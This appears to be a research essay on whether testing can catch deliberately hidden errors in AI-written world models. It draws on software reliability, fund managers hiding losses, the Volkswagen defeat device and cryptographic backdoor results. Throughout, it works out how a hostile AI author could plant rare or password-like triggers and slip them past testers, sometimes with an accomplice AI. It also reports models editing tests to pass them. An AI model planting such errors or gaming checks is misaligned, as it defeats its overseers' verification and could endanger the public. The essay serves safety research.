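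Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used the same formula for the chance that a program fails at least once in n inputs. Designers of systems such as aircraft controls may aim for a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers running one copy of such a system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

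Systems that work slowly but that testers can run fast are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. World models do not benefit in the same way, because testers can run the program quickly but must still wait for the real event to compare with its prediction.

### Honest mistakes and placed errors

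The limit applies to any error, whoever made it, but the author's intent affects how much harm the errors that survive a test are likely to do.

An honest author makes mistakes without regard to how much harm they would do. Suppose a model covers 10,000 kinds of situation, and ten of them would lead to disaster if the model wrongly called them safe. If an honest mistake is equally likely to affect any kind, it has a one in 1,000 chance of affecting a dangerous one, and even then it may err on the side of caution. A hostile author would always pick one of the ten and have the model call it safe. Testers who believe the author is honest can therefore treat a small remaining error rate as a small risk. If the author may be hostile, they have to assume that all of the remaining error is where it would do the most harm.

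Honest mistakes also tend to be easier to find, because they often affect many predictions. A wrong reaction rate affects every prediction that uses it, and testing removes such common errors first. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. After the first repair, the program failed on 98% of inputs, and after the sixth it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. But each fault took longer to find than the last. By extrapolating, Butler and Finelli estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard for flight controls, and that the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A hostile author can avoid the common faults and insert one as rare as the 23rd.

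Honest authors can also make errors where observations do not reach, because they know least about situations for which they have no data, and testers have few observations there too. In an online discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, one participant gave two examples from machine learning. A network trained to distinguish types of tank learned to distinguish night from day, and an agent trained to collect coins learned to go to the right. In both cases more than one pattern fitted the training data, and the system learned the wrong one. Nobody made these errors on purpose, but more data of the same kind would not have exposed them.

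### Why a dangerous situation may go unobserved

The obstacle in the calculation above is rarity, which an author can easily arrange. If three conditions, such as a heatwave, a failed backup generator and a blocked valve, are independent and each occurs 1% of the time, all three will occur together only about once in a million observations. In 100,000 observations, testers will see each condition about 1,000 times. They may reasonably feel that they have covered all three, although they have probably never seen them together. More observations do make this less of a problem.

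If the situation arises only from actions that nobody has yet taken, more observations do not help. During the test b is zero, so the test's advantage is zero for any N, but b may be large later. Passive records show the consequences of what people and existing machines do, whereas part of the appeal of a powerful AI is that it would do new things. Dalrymple and colleagues say that using such an AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume it will face different situations in use than in the test. An AI that searches for plans the model rates highly may even steer towards situations where the model is wrong.

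The error can also lie further in the future than any observation. Suppose a model correctly predicts how a protective coating behaves for 20 years but fails to predict that it breaks down after 30. Watching ten thousand samples for five years would not show what happens in year 30. Testers can run the program forward to that year in seconds, but they have no real coating of that age to compare with the result. They could heat new samples to age them faster, but the comparison would then rely on a theory of how heat speeds up ageing, and that theory may be part of the model being tested.

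In other cases, testers could make the observation but must not, because making it could cause a disaster. For example, they could release an altered virus to find out whether it spreads between people. Experiments on cells or animals are safer and may expose many errors, but predicting from those results what would happen in human populations still requires a model. An author whose model is right about cells and animals but wrong about that step would pass every experiment an ethics committee would allow.

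Several of these obstacles can apply to the same error. The dangerous DNA sequence at the start of this section is rare among all possible orders, nobody has made it, and only an outbreak would reveal its full effect.

### Fund managers who hide their losses

Investors face a version of this problem when they judge a fund manager by past returns. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can imitate the record of a skilled one by concentrating all the losses in a rare event.

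Suppose the manager has $100 million and wants to report a return 10% above the benchmark, the return investors could have earned elsewhere. The manager sells options that pay a total of $110 million if the stock market falls below a certain level by a certain date, and sets the level so that buyers will pay a fair price of $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million. If the market stays above the level, the fund keeps all of it and reports the 10% gain. If the market falls below the level, which has at most a one in 11 chance of happening, the fund pays out everything it has.

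The manager can repeat the trick every year. The fund's chance of surviving for ten years is at least 1 divided by 1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. Foster and Young assume a 5% return on safe assets and the usual hedge fund fees, 2% of the fund plus 20% of the profits above the benchmark. Under these assumptions, the manager's expected fees over the decade exceed $40 million, although the fund has not beaten the benchmark on average. The method can imitate any series of returns at or above the benchmark, even if the manager doesn't know how a skilled rival earns them.

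The ten-year record is weak evidence of skill. A manager who could reliably beat the benchmark by 10% would certainly produce it, and the imitator produces it at least 38.6% of the time, so the likelihood ratio in favour of skill is at most 2.6 to 1. Monthly statements would not be stronger evidence, because the imitator can spread the same gains over 120 months.

Standard statistics can be badly misleading about such a fund. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) invented a "Piggyback Fund" that follows the US stock market and adds 2% every six months, with about a 2% chance each time of losing everything. In the t-test, the usual test for skill, a score of about 2 counts as evidence. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway scored 3.9, and the Piggyback Fund's simulated record scored 17. They also describe a version with small random variations that make its monthly returns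 look ordinary. It would last about 25 years on average before collapsing.

Foster and colleagues propose a test that measures how much the fund has grown, after subtracting the return on safe assets and correcting for market movements, without looking for the hidden risk. An unskilled manager has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching twenty-fold growth, however the strategy hides its risks, so an investor who wants 5% significance has to wait for that much growth. At 4% a year, this would take about 76 years. A refined version, based on hypothetically borrowing money to invest more in the fund, can give a result sooner.

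Real hedge funds do carry risks of this kind. In *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, Jiang and Kelly (2012) found that the funds hit hardest in the 1998 financial crisis also did predictably worse than others in 2007–2008. This suggests that a crisis can expose a weakness that is not visible in calm years. It does not show that the managers hid the risk on purpose, but Foster and Young argue that intent makes little difference to investors, who lose the same money whether the manager is a fraud or merely overconfident.

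An author of a world model is in some ways better placed than the fund manager. The manager can fake larger gains only by taking on a larger hidden risk of collapse, while the author can match every ordinary observation and still make the trigger as rare as it likes. But the manager collects fees even if the collapse never comes, whereas a hostile author gains only if the AI reaches the error.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no method of payment based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after losses does not solve the problem unless managers also disclose their positions and strategies. Someone who could see the options would understand the risk at once. A world model written in code is already open to inspection, but disclosure helps much less if its author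 has obfuscated the code.

### How much the reply assumes

The reply assumes that the author knows or can guess what the testers will observe. This assumption is easily met for most of the obstacles described above, since any author can guess that the testers will not release a virus or wait 30 years.

Hiding an error by rarity alone takes a little more knowledge. With 100,000 observations and 100 million uses, the author can choose any trigger that occurs between once in two million and once in 33 million situations. The error then has at least a 95% chance of appearing in use and at most a 5% chance of appearing in the test. An author who aims for the middle of that range can misjudge the frequency by a factor of four in either direction. A larger misjudgement is risky. For example, if the trigger actually occurs once in 100,000 situations, the test will probably include it.

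The author also has to get nearly everything else right, because an ordinary mistake could get the model rejected before anyone relied on it. This is hard for a model of human biology or the economy, but the developers' plan already requires an AI that can write an accurate model. Such an AI can probably also write one that is accurate except for a single deliberate error.

All of this assumes that testers are passive. If they can choose their experiments, they may test the cases where the author put the error, so the author also has to predict their choices.

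The assumption that the AI will still reach the error in use is stronger, and it depends on how people use the model. If the conditions of use match those of the test, the same bound applies to users as to testers, so the chance of reaching the set in U uses is at most Ub. With b at one in a million and 10,000 uses, that chance is at most 1%. The reply is therefore weaker for a model that people use a limited number of times, in familiar conditions, and then retire.

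Conditions often change, however, and sometimes people change them on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and that users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone who knew the trigger could help a hostile author by ordering the dangerous sequence on the first day of use. The AI that uses the model could also cause the trigger if it shared the author's aims. The error would then almost certainly matter in use, even though the test had almost no chance of revealing it. This version of the reply assumes more, because the author needs an accomplice, or at least another AI that has the same aims and can recognise the trigger.

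Even if the author has no accomplice, the developers have to decide how small a chance of reaching the error is acceptable. Over 10,000 uses, a 1% chance might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a broken machine, but they might want one in a million if it is a pandemic. That requires b to be below one in 10 billion, and the developers would need about 30 billion observations without a clash to be 95% confident that it is.

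## What prediction checks on current world models catch and miss

Researchers already ask language models to write world models as code, and accept or reject each program by checking its predictions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for AI agents, explains that these programs are appealing because their predictions are exactly repeatable and because people can read them and verify them separately from the language model that wrote them.

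Most of the evidence comes from games and small simulated environments. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) notes that earlier work of this kind covered only text and grid worlds, and develops a method for more complex settings. No AI in these experiments was trying to hide a dangerous error. Most of the errors were accidents, so they show which situations ordinary tests leave out, but they do not show that a hostile author could get a false model accepted.

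### Programs that must reproduce the record

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early system with a very simple acceptance test. An agent acts in a simulated environment and records every *transition*: the state it was in, the action it took, and the state and reward that followed. GPT-4 then writes a Python program that must predict the resulting state and reward exactly for every recorded transition. If the program gets some wrong, GPT-4 receives those cases and revises the code. This test only suits environments where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

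One of the environments was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built its model from the agent's first 50 actions, and the model also worked on levels with more boxes. Sokoban was almost certainly in GPT-4's training data. Tang and colleagues therefore added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned that rule too.

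Fifty transitions are weak evidence by themselves. Even if someone had collected them independently after GPT-4 finished the program, they would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing an error only if it spoiled about 6% of predictions or more. They are weaker evidence than that because GPT-4 wrote the program to fit them. The program's success on new levels therefore owes a lot to what GPT-4 already knew about such puzzles. Developers cannot rely on an author's knowledge in this way if the author may be hostile.

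When several programs fit the record equally well, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach a reward. If the goal is to open a door with a key, the program may predict a reward for touching the key, and the agent tests this by trying it. Tang and colleagues prove that an agent working this way reaches its goal within D × (K + 1) actions, provided the true rules are among the programs it can write. D is the number of actions on the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. K is the size of the largest set of observations in which each one rules out some program that fits all the others.

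The proof covers only how soon the agent reaches its goal, so the program may still be wrong about places the agent never visited. Optimism is a sensible rule in a puzzle, where a wrong guess wastes a few moves, but it would be a bad rule for a safety proof because the optimistic program could be the one that predicts a dangerous action is harmless.

### Accuracy on new games

It is better to test the finished program on data withheld from the model that wrote it. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* for ten two-player games, four of which they had invented. For each game, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and the records of five matches. They turned each recorded move into automatic tests of the next position, the rewards and the legal moves. Gemini revised the program until it passed every test or used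 up its budget. The researchers then tested the finished program on 10,000 transitions from 100 further matches, in which each player either moved at random or used a search program that had access to the true rules.

For the five games without hidden information, such as Connect Four and backgammon, Gemini wrote correct programs that also did well on the new games. For four of the five games that hide some information from the players, the programs scored 100% on the recorded games and between 98.1% and 100% on the new ones. For the fifth, gin rummy, the program still passed only about 80% of its tests after 500 attempts. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that the game's complicated scoring was the cause.

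For safety, the small errors are more worrying than the failure on gin rummy. Developers would know not to trust the gin rummy program, because it never passed its acceptance test. The program for a bargaining game passed its test perfectly and then got 1.7% of the new transitions wrong. A 95% chance of catching an error that common requires about 170 independent observations, and five games supply far fewer because the moves within a game depend on one another.

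These errors did little harm in play. In nine of the ten games, search programs that used the AI-written models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly. A model that is 98% accurate can therefore be good enough in practice, but testers cannot tell from the average which 2% is wrong.

### A missing rule that random play rarely reaches

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) tested how much harm a small error can do when it affects situations that matter. Small OpenAI models wrote programs to simulate several games, and a program passed if it reproduced every transition in about 40 randomly played games.

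This test worked well when the written rules were complete and the games were small. Almost every program either failed it or was correct wherever Aguilar Martín checked. Tic-tac-toe could be checked completely, and a program that passed the test had no error that could affect play in any of the game's 5,478 reachable positions.

Aguilar Martín then left out a rule on purpose. In a chess variant on a 5×5 board, if neither side has won after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between search programs, which tend to last longer. There is a 36% chance that it decides none of 40 randomly played games.

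The language model wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules, each with its own sample of games:

| Sample of random games | Programs | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Included a game decided by the missing rule | 10 | 0 |
| Included no such game | 10 | 9 |

The tenth program in the second group failed because of unrelated mistakes. Search programs using the nine that passed scored 34.5% against an opponent that knew the true rules, compared with 49.9% when both players knew them. In a separate comparison, a hand-written program that lacked only this rule was right about more than 98% of the positions that came up in its own search.

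Both sides can cite this result. The check rejected all ten programs whose samples contained a relevant game, using only their failed predictions. It also passed nearly every program whose sample contained none, as the bound on passive testing implies. The experimenter made the omission deliberately, and the language model did nothing to conceal it.

Rules that seldom decide random games but matter in serious play were surprisingly hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried six others in Connect Four and the chess variant. Two seldom decided random games, but they also made little difference to serious play. The four that mattered decided between 12% and 75% of random games, so even a short test would have included them. The 100-move rule is unusual because 43% of games between search programs reach the move limit, compared with 3% of random games. These results are mildly encouraging for testers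 because they suggest that only some rules allow an error to be both rare in random play and important in serious play. But six rules in two board games are a small sample, and a hostile author needs only one suitable rule.

Tests drawn from serious play can catch flaws that random play misses. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to defeat random testing, a flawed program made no mistakes in 8,156 checks over 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the random games with a game by a trusted player, the program failed four of 8,190 checks. However, the trusted player used the true rules, and developers who need a world model of human biology have no such player.

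A test can also leave out a kind of prediction. Aguilar Martín asked for a program for a version of tic-tac-toe in which players see only part of the board, without explaining which part. The program passed because it got every move right. The test didn't check its predictions of what each player could see, which were right only 2% of the time.

The language model still left out the chess rule when shown more examples. With 54 real cases and 12 rounds of revision, its program matched 95.9% of the transitions but lacked the rule. With 120 artificial cases, a larger model wrote a program that matched almost nothing. Two models then each wrote 60 programs, some from as many as 200 recorded games, and none of the programs included the rule. When Aguilar Martín stated the rule in the instructions, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt. A failed prediction may therefore justify rejecting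 a model without showing developers how to get a better one.

### A taxi model that gets lost after detours

World models can also form inside neural networks that learn only to predict the next item in a sequence. Such models correspond to the lower levels of the guaranteed-safe framework because people cannot read them like code. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan.

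The networks proposed a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by their outputs, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Random detours exposed the problem. The network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% of the time when detours replaced 1% of its turns, and 8% of the time when they replaced 10%.

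A near-perfect score on an easy test can mean very little. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the columns are tall enough, a program that picks one of the seven at random and keeps no record of the board will nearly always make a legal move. With 1,000 rows, it does so in more than 99% of positions. Testers who see only the legality score could wrongly conclude that the program has learned the game.

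Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute part of this account. They found an accurate map inside one of the taxi networks, which was trained on random routes rather than shortest ones. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They conclude that the network makes illegal turns because it sometimes fails to track the taxi's position on that map, as the signal for the correct intersection weakens and signals for other intersections interfere with it.

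The signal weakened most sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. A tester who samples ordinary rides would rarely see this, because only 0.1% of situations in those rides are like it, compared with 5.4% in a harder test with more distant destinations. Of these accidental errors, this one is the closest to a confined error, although the network also makes illegal turns elsewhere. In the harder test, 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn, and the figure was 25.6% when the researchers kept forcing the taxi onto unlikely turns.

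The disagreement also shows that a failed check can be hard to interpret. One of the 2024 tests takes two routes to the same intersection and compares how the network continues from each. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 such pairs and found that the network had the location right in every one, including the 94 that had failed. The errors came later in the ride, although the different continuations seemed to mean that the network had not recognised the two places as the same. A developer needs to know this to repair the network, but not to decide whether to rely on its predictions.

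In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan applied a similar idea to physics. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Because accurate paths don't guarantee accurate forces, testers have to check predictions about forces if a safety proof depends on them.

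### Programs fitted to the test

Even an author with no dishonest intent can pass a test by fitting the program to the test data. The simplest case is a lookup table of every recorded transition, which reproduces the record perfectly but cannot predict any transition outside it.

Something similar, though less extreme, happened when Lehrach and colleagues made their task harder by leaving each player's cards or other secrets out of the records. The tests could then only check whether a program found a hidden history that explained what the player had seen. Programs for three of the games still passed all the recorded cases, but on new games their scores fell to 97% for a simple form of poker, 95% for an invented game called Quadranto and 67% for bargaining.

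The usual defence is to hold some data back. In *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes and repairs world models for seven text-based environments, including a maze, a word game and a simulated shop. The system accepts a repair only if it improves the world model's predictions on a second set of recordings, which the language model did not use to write the first version. Repeated repairs could fit the world model to that second set as well, so the researchers kept a third set for the final evaluation.

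Held-out data works well against accidental overfitting, because a program that has merely memorised its examples will fail on new ones. It protects much less against an error confined to particular situations. Held-out recordings normally come from the same source as the rest, so a situation missing from one set is probably missing from the others too.

Bai and colleagues also found that better predictions can lead to worse decisions. One version of their system has a memory for exact wording, which helps it reproduce the text the environment will display. That version predicted the text more accurately, but agents made worse choices with it than with the plain version, which had an average success rate of 76.4%. Much of the text is the same whichever action the agent takes, so a program can gain points for wording and still be wrong about the differences between actions, which a verifier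 would need.

AI authors also sometimes exploit tests in ways their instructions rule out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives language models programming tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass means that the model broke the instructions to satisfy the tests, for example by adding a special case for the tested input or by editing the tests. Leading models of the time passed often enough that the researchers treated this behaviour as a practical problem.

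This is evidence that some AI authors will tailor their programs to a test they can see. It is weaker evidence about hostile authors, because a model that is only trying to pass has no reason to prefer a dangerous error to a harmless one. Testers of world models also have a defence that these programming tasks lacked, because they can collect observations after the author hands over the program.

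### What safety evaluations measure

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to establish safety. It separates results about a model's predictions from results about the plans an AI makes with it, how the AI then behaves, and what happens in operation. Good results on predictions do not guarantee good results on the rest, because a planner may steer towards the model's mistakes.

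Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that learns mostly in the main corridor and then notices a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there. The model could have an excellent prediction record across all the robot's journeys, because nearly all of them were in the corridor, and still cause a collision when the planner chose the shortcut.

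Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a record of what usually happens may not show what an intervention would do. A model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how the danger changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades. Zou wants a model's safety claims to come with the conditions under which they hold. This would at least give testers predictions to check under changed conditions, which a sample of ordinary driving might not include.

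Wang and colleagues also discuss using world models to evaluate another AI, which is close to the role these models have in guaranteed-safe AI. The value of such an evaluation depends on how independent the model is of the evaluated AI and how well it covers the conditions in which that AI will work. Prediction checks on past data mainly help assess coverage and provide little evidence about independence, which matters most if the AI that wrote the model shares the aims of the AI that the verifier is supposed to check.

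Most research on deliberate attacks concerns outsiders. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, lists five kinds of attacker, most of whom tamper with a model's inputs, probe it from outside or corrupt its training data. The one most like a hostile author is an insider who knows the whole system and plants a backdoor during training. Parmar's experiments, however, disturb a model's observations and measure how the resulting error develops over later steps. They do not show how often an author who knows that testers will check the model's predictions could get a planted error past them.

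## Whether a critic can find the observation that exposes the error

The bound on passive testing does not apply to critics who choose their experiments, and one well-chosen experiment can replace millions of passive observations. In the example of a heatwave, a failed backup generator and a blocked valve, a critic who suspects that combination can wait for a hot day, switch off the generator, block the valve and make a single observation.

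A critic who doesn't know which combination of conditions matters can still avoid trying them all. Suppose testers can switch 100 conditions on or off, and the model is wrong whenever three particular ones are on. If the critic tosses a coin for each condition, on average one test in eight will have all three on, and 23 tests give a 95% chance of hitting the error. The author can respond by making the error take effect only when the other 97 conditions are off. The critic then has to try each set of three separately, and there are 161,700 of them. How much a critic gains from choosing the tests therefore depends on how well it can guess what the author did.

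### Three tasks for a critic

A critic of a world model could attempt three different things:

- Locate the flaw, by pointing to the faulty rule in the model.
- Find a revealing situation, meaning one in which the model's prediction is wrong.
- Carry out the observation in that situation, which shows that the prediction fails.

Debate in its original form asks for the flaw itself. The case for testing needs only a revealing situation and an observation. Any of the three can be hard while the others are easy:

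| Error | Locating the flaw | Finding a revealing situation | Carrying out the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long false argument that RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factors | Infeasible | Easy, because most bases are witnesses | Easy, a short calculation |
| A model that misses the failure of a coating after 30 years | Hard in a large model | Easy, by asking about old coatings | Takes 30 years |
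| A false claim that an altered virus cannot spread between people | Hard in a large model | Easy for anyone who suspects that virus | Could start an outbreak |
| A rule that calls any DNA order safe if it contains a secret password | Easy if the rule is in plain view | Infeasible without the password | Easy |

In the password example, someone can read the rule and see that the program checks for a password without being able to work out what it is, because programs usually store only a scrambled form of a password.

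An error that makes many predictions wrong, as a false claim about prime factors does, is easier to expose with an observation than to locate in the model. A confined error makes very few predictions wrong, so the critic needs another clue, such as the author's intent. In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of situation, a hostile author always puts the error in one of the ten dangerous kinds. If all kinds are equally common, a passive tester sees one of those ten about once in 1,000 observations. A critic who can tell which kinds are dangerous can test only those, without understanding how the model works.

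Critics may also know some of the right answers already. Biologists know that certain toxins are harmful, so a critic can run the model on thousands of variants of those toxins without doing any laboratory work. If the model classifies an unmistakable toxin as harmless, earlier experiments already show that it is wrong. This works only for known dangers. For others, the critic needs another guide, such as disagreement with a second model.

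### The Volkswagen emissions tests

Testers showed that Volkswagen's diesel cars were rigged before anyone had found the rigged part. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, using a fixed, published driving cycle. The cars' software included a "defeat device" that kept emissions low during the official test but not on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, they drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and two of the three were also tested in a laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor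 of 5 to 20, according to the university's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

According to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), the ICCT set out to convince European lawmakers that low diesel emissions were feasible, not to catch a fraud. The engineers tested the cars between March and May 2013 and submitted their final report in May 2014. Volkswagen engineers admitted to the defeat device almost 16 months later, in September 2015. The project was also cheap. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on it, put the award at about $69,387.

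The Volkswagen case supports the argument that a failed prediction can show that a product is flawed even when nobody has located the flaw. However, the software behaved well in one narrow situation, the official test, and badly in ordinary driving, so the engineers only had to test the cars on the road to expose the fault. A hostile author of a world model would do the reverse and confine the bad behaviour to a narrow situation.

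Road tests would have been much less likely to catch a fault of that kind. ICCT (2014) gathered data on 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving, and called the result the most comprehensive report so far on how the newest diesel cars performed on the road. If the trips were independent, a fault would have to affect at least 3% of trips for the tests to have a 95% chance of catching it.

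### Searching for rare failures

Researchers have developed more efficient ways to look for rare failures than random testing. In an early example, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an AI agent fail. They tried it on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated human body that had to stay standing.

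The body fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, which gave the network too few failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained it on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. They then drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only from the one the network rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed.

| Task | Attempts to find one failure, random testing | Attempts to find one failure, guided search |
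|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five agents. For the standing task, the search took about six minutes, after 70 minutes spent training the network, while random testing took 77 hours. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more attempts than the agent had made in all its training. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the agent by random testing, 36 had not fallen once by the end.

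The method assumes that earlier versions fail in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient otherwise. A hostile author can break this assumption by adding the error only to the final draft of the model. Failures were also easy to recognise in these tasks because the simulator shows whether the car has crashed, whereas only someone who knows the right prediction can recognise a wrong one.

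More recent work, motivated by the scale at which language models are used, estimates how often a model will produce some rare output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

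One common method is *importance sampling*, in which testers alter the model or its inputs so that the rare event happens more often, then correct for the alteration. If the alteration makes an event 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of an event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) applied this to inputs, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given question. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* explains that an event can happen in several ways, and the altered version may seldom produce some of them. The estimate can then be badly wrong even though the testers see many failures. A planted trigger could easily be among the ways they miss.

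Another method, *splitting*, breaks a very rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened. Testers keep the runs that complete a step and use copies of them to attempt the next. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do something similar with partly written answers, moving effort towards the beginnings that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Their method doesn't require training a second model.

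*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs that small language models produce with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that searched through input texts often found none that produced the output, and so estimated its probability as zero. This is the worst kind of mistake in a safety test, because it makes the model seem safer than it is. Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's internal activity instead of its input. This gave fewer zero estimates and often beat the best existing method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the existing method could do better, because it tended to estimate too high.

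All of these methods need a sign that the search is getting closer. An author can remove any such sign by making the trigger work like a password, so that a nearly correct guess has the same effect as a completely wrong one. If the trigger is one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, a blind search takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ tries on average, or about 290 years at a billion tries a second. A million computers working at that speed would need less than three hours. But the author can easily double the length of the password, and the same computers would then need about five million billion years.

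A DNA order is long enough to contain such a password. Each position holds one of four letters, so 32 positions allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. The author could write a model that is right about every toxin unless the order also contains one particular 32-letter sequence. A critic who knows exactly which sequences are toxic would still not find the error.

The disadvantage of such a trigger for the author is that nobody will produce it by accident. If each of ten billion orders had a random run of letters in that place, the chance that any of them matched would be about one in two billion. An AI that searches for plans the model rates highly would not find the trigger either, since it has no more information about the trigger than the critic does. The author therefore needs an accomplice who knows the trigger. Without one, the author has to use a trigger that can occur naturally, which critics have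 a better chance of guessing.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors defeat every practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company could still plant a backdoor. It could then sell customers a tiny change to their application, such as to a few digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

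Their *black-box* result concerns testers who can submit any input and see the answer. It assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a dishonest company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. Having the code does not help the tester find such an input, although a careful reader might notice the added mechanism, which this version does not hide. Seeing inputs that activate the backdoor does not help anyone make new ones.

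The *white-box* result concerns testers who also have the complete network and its training data. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, no efficient tester can tell whether the network contains a backdoor. The proof for one kind assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees one altered input can activate it on others. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could be both invisible in the code and impossible to copy.

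*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022) shows that a critic who chooses every experiment can still fail to find the error if the model's author can use cryptography. This limit on active critics is separate from the bound on passive testing. But the guarantees cover only testers with limited computing power, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the 2022 paper does not establish how much more the holder of the backdoor can do than an ordinary attacker.

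An attacker who can only corrupt the training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who add examples with false labels and rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. Otherwise, the attacker cannot install it. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

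This helps developers who trust the AI that writes the world model but not all of its training data. It helps less against a hostile author, who can write the trigger directly into the code. The defender also needs examples of the trigger and may have none before the first accident.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Even if a critic cannot find the trigger, it might recognise the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no to each input:

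1. The attacker chooses an honest function and decides how often each input occurs.
2. Chance selects one input as the trigger, according to those frequencies.
3. The attacker writes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the honest function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

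The defender can read the function and run it on other inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender can win half the time by guessing.

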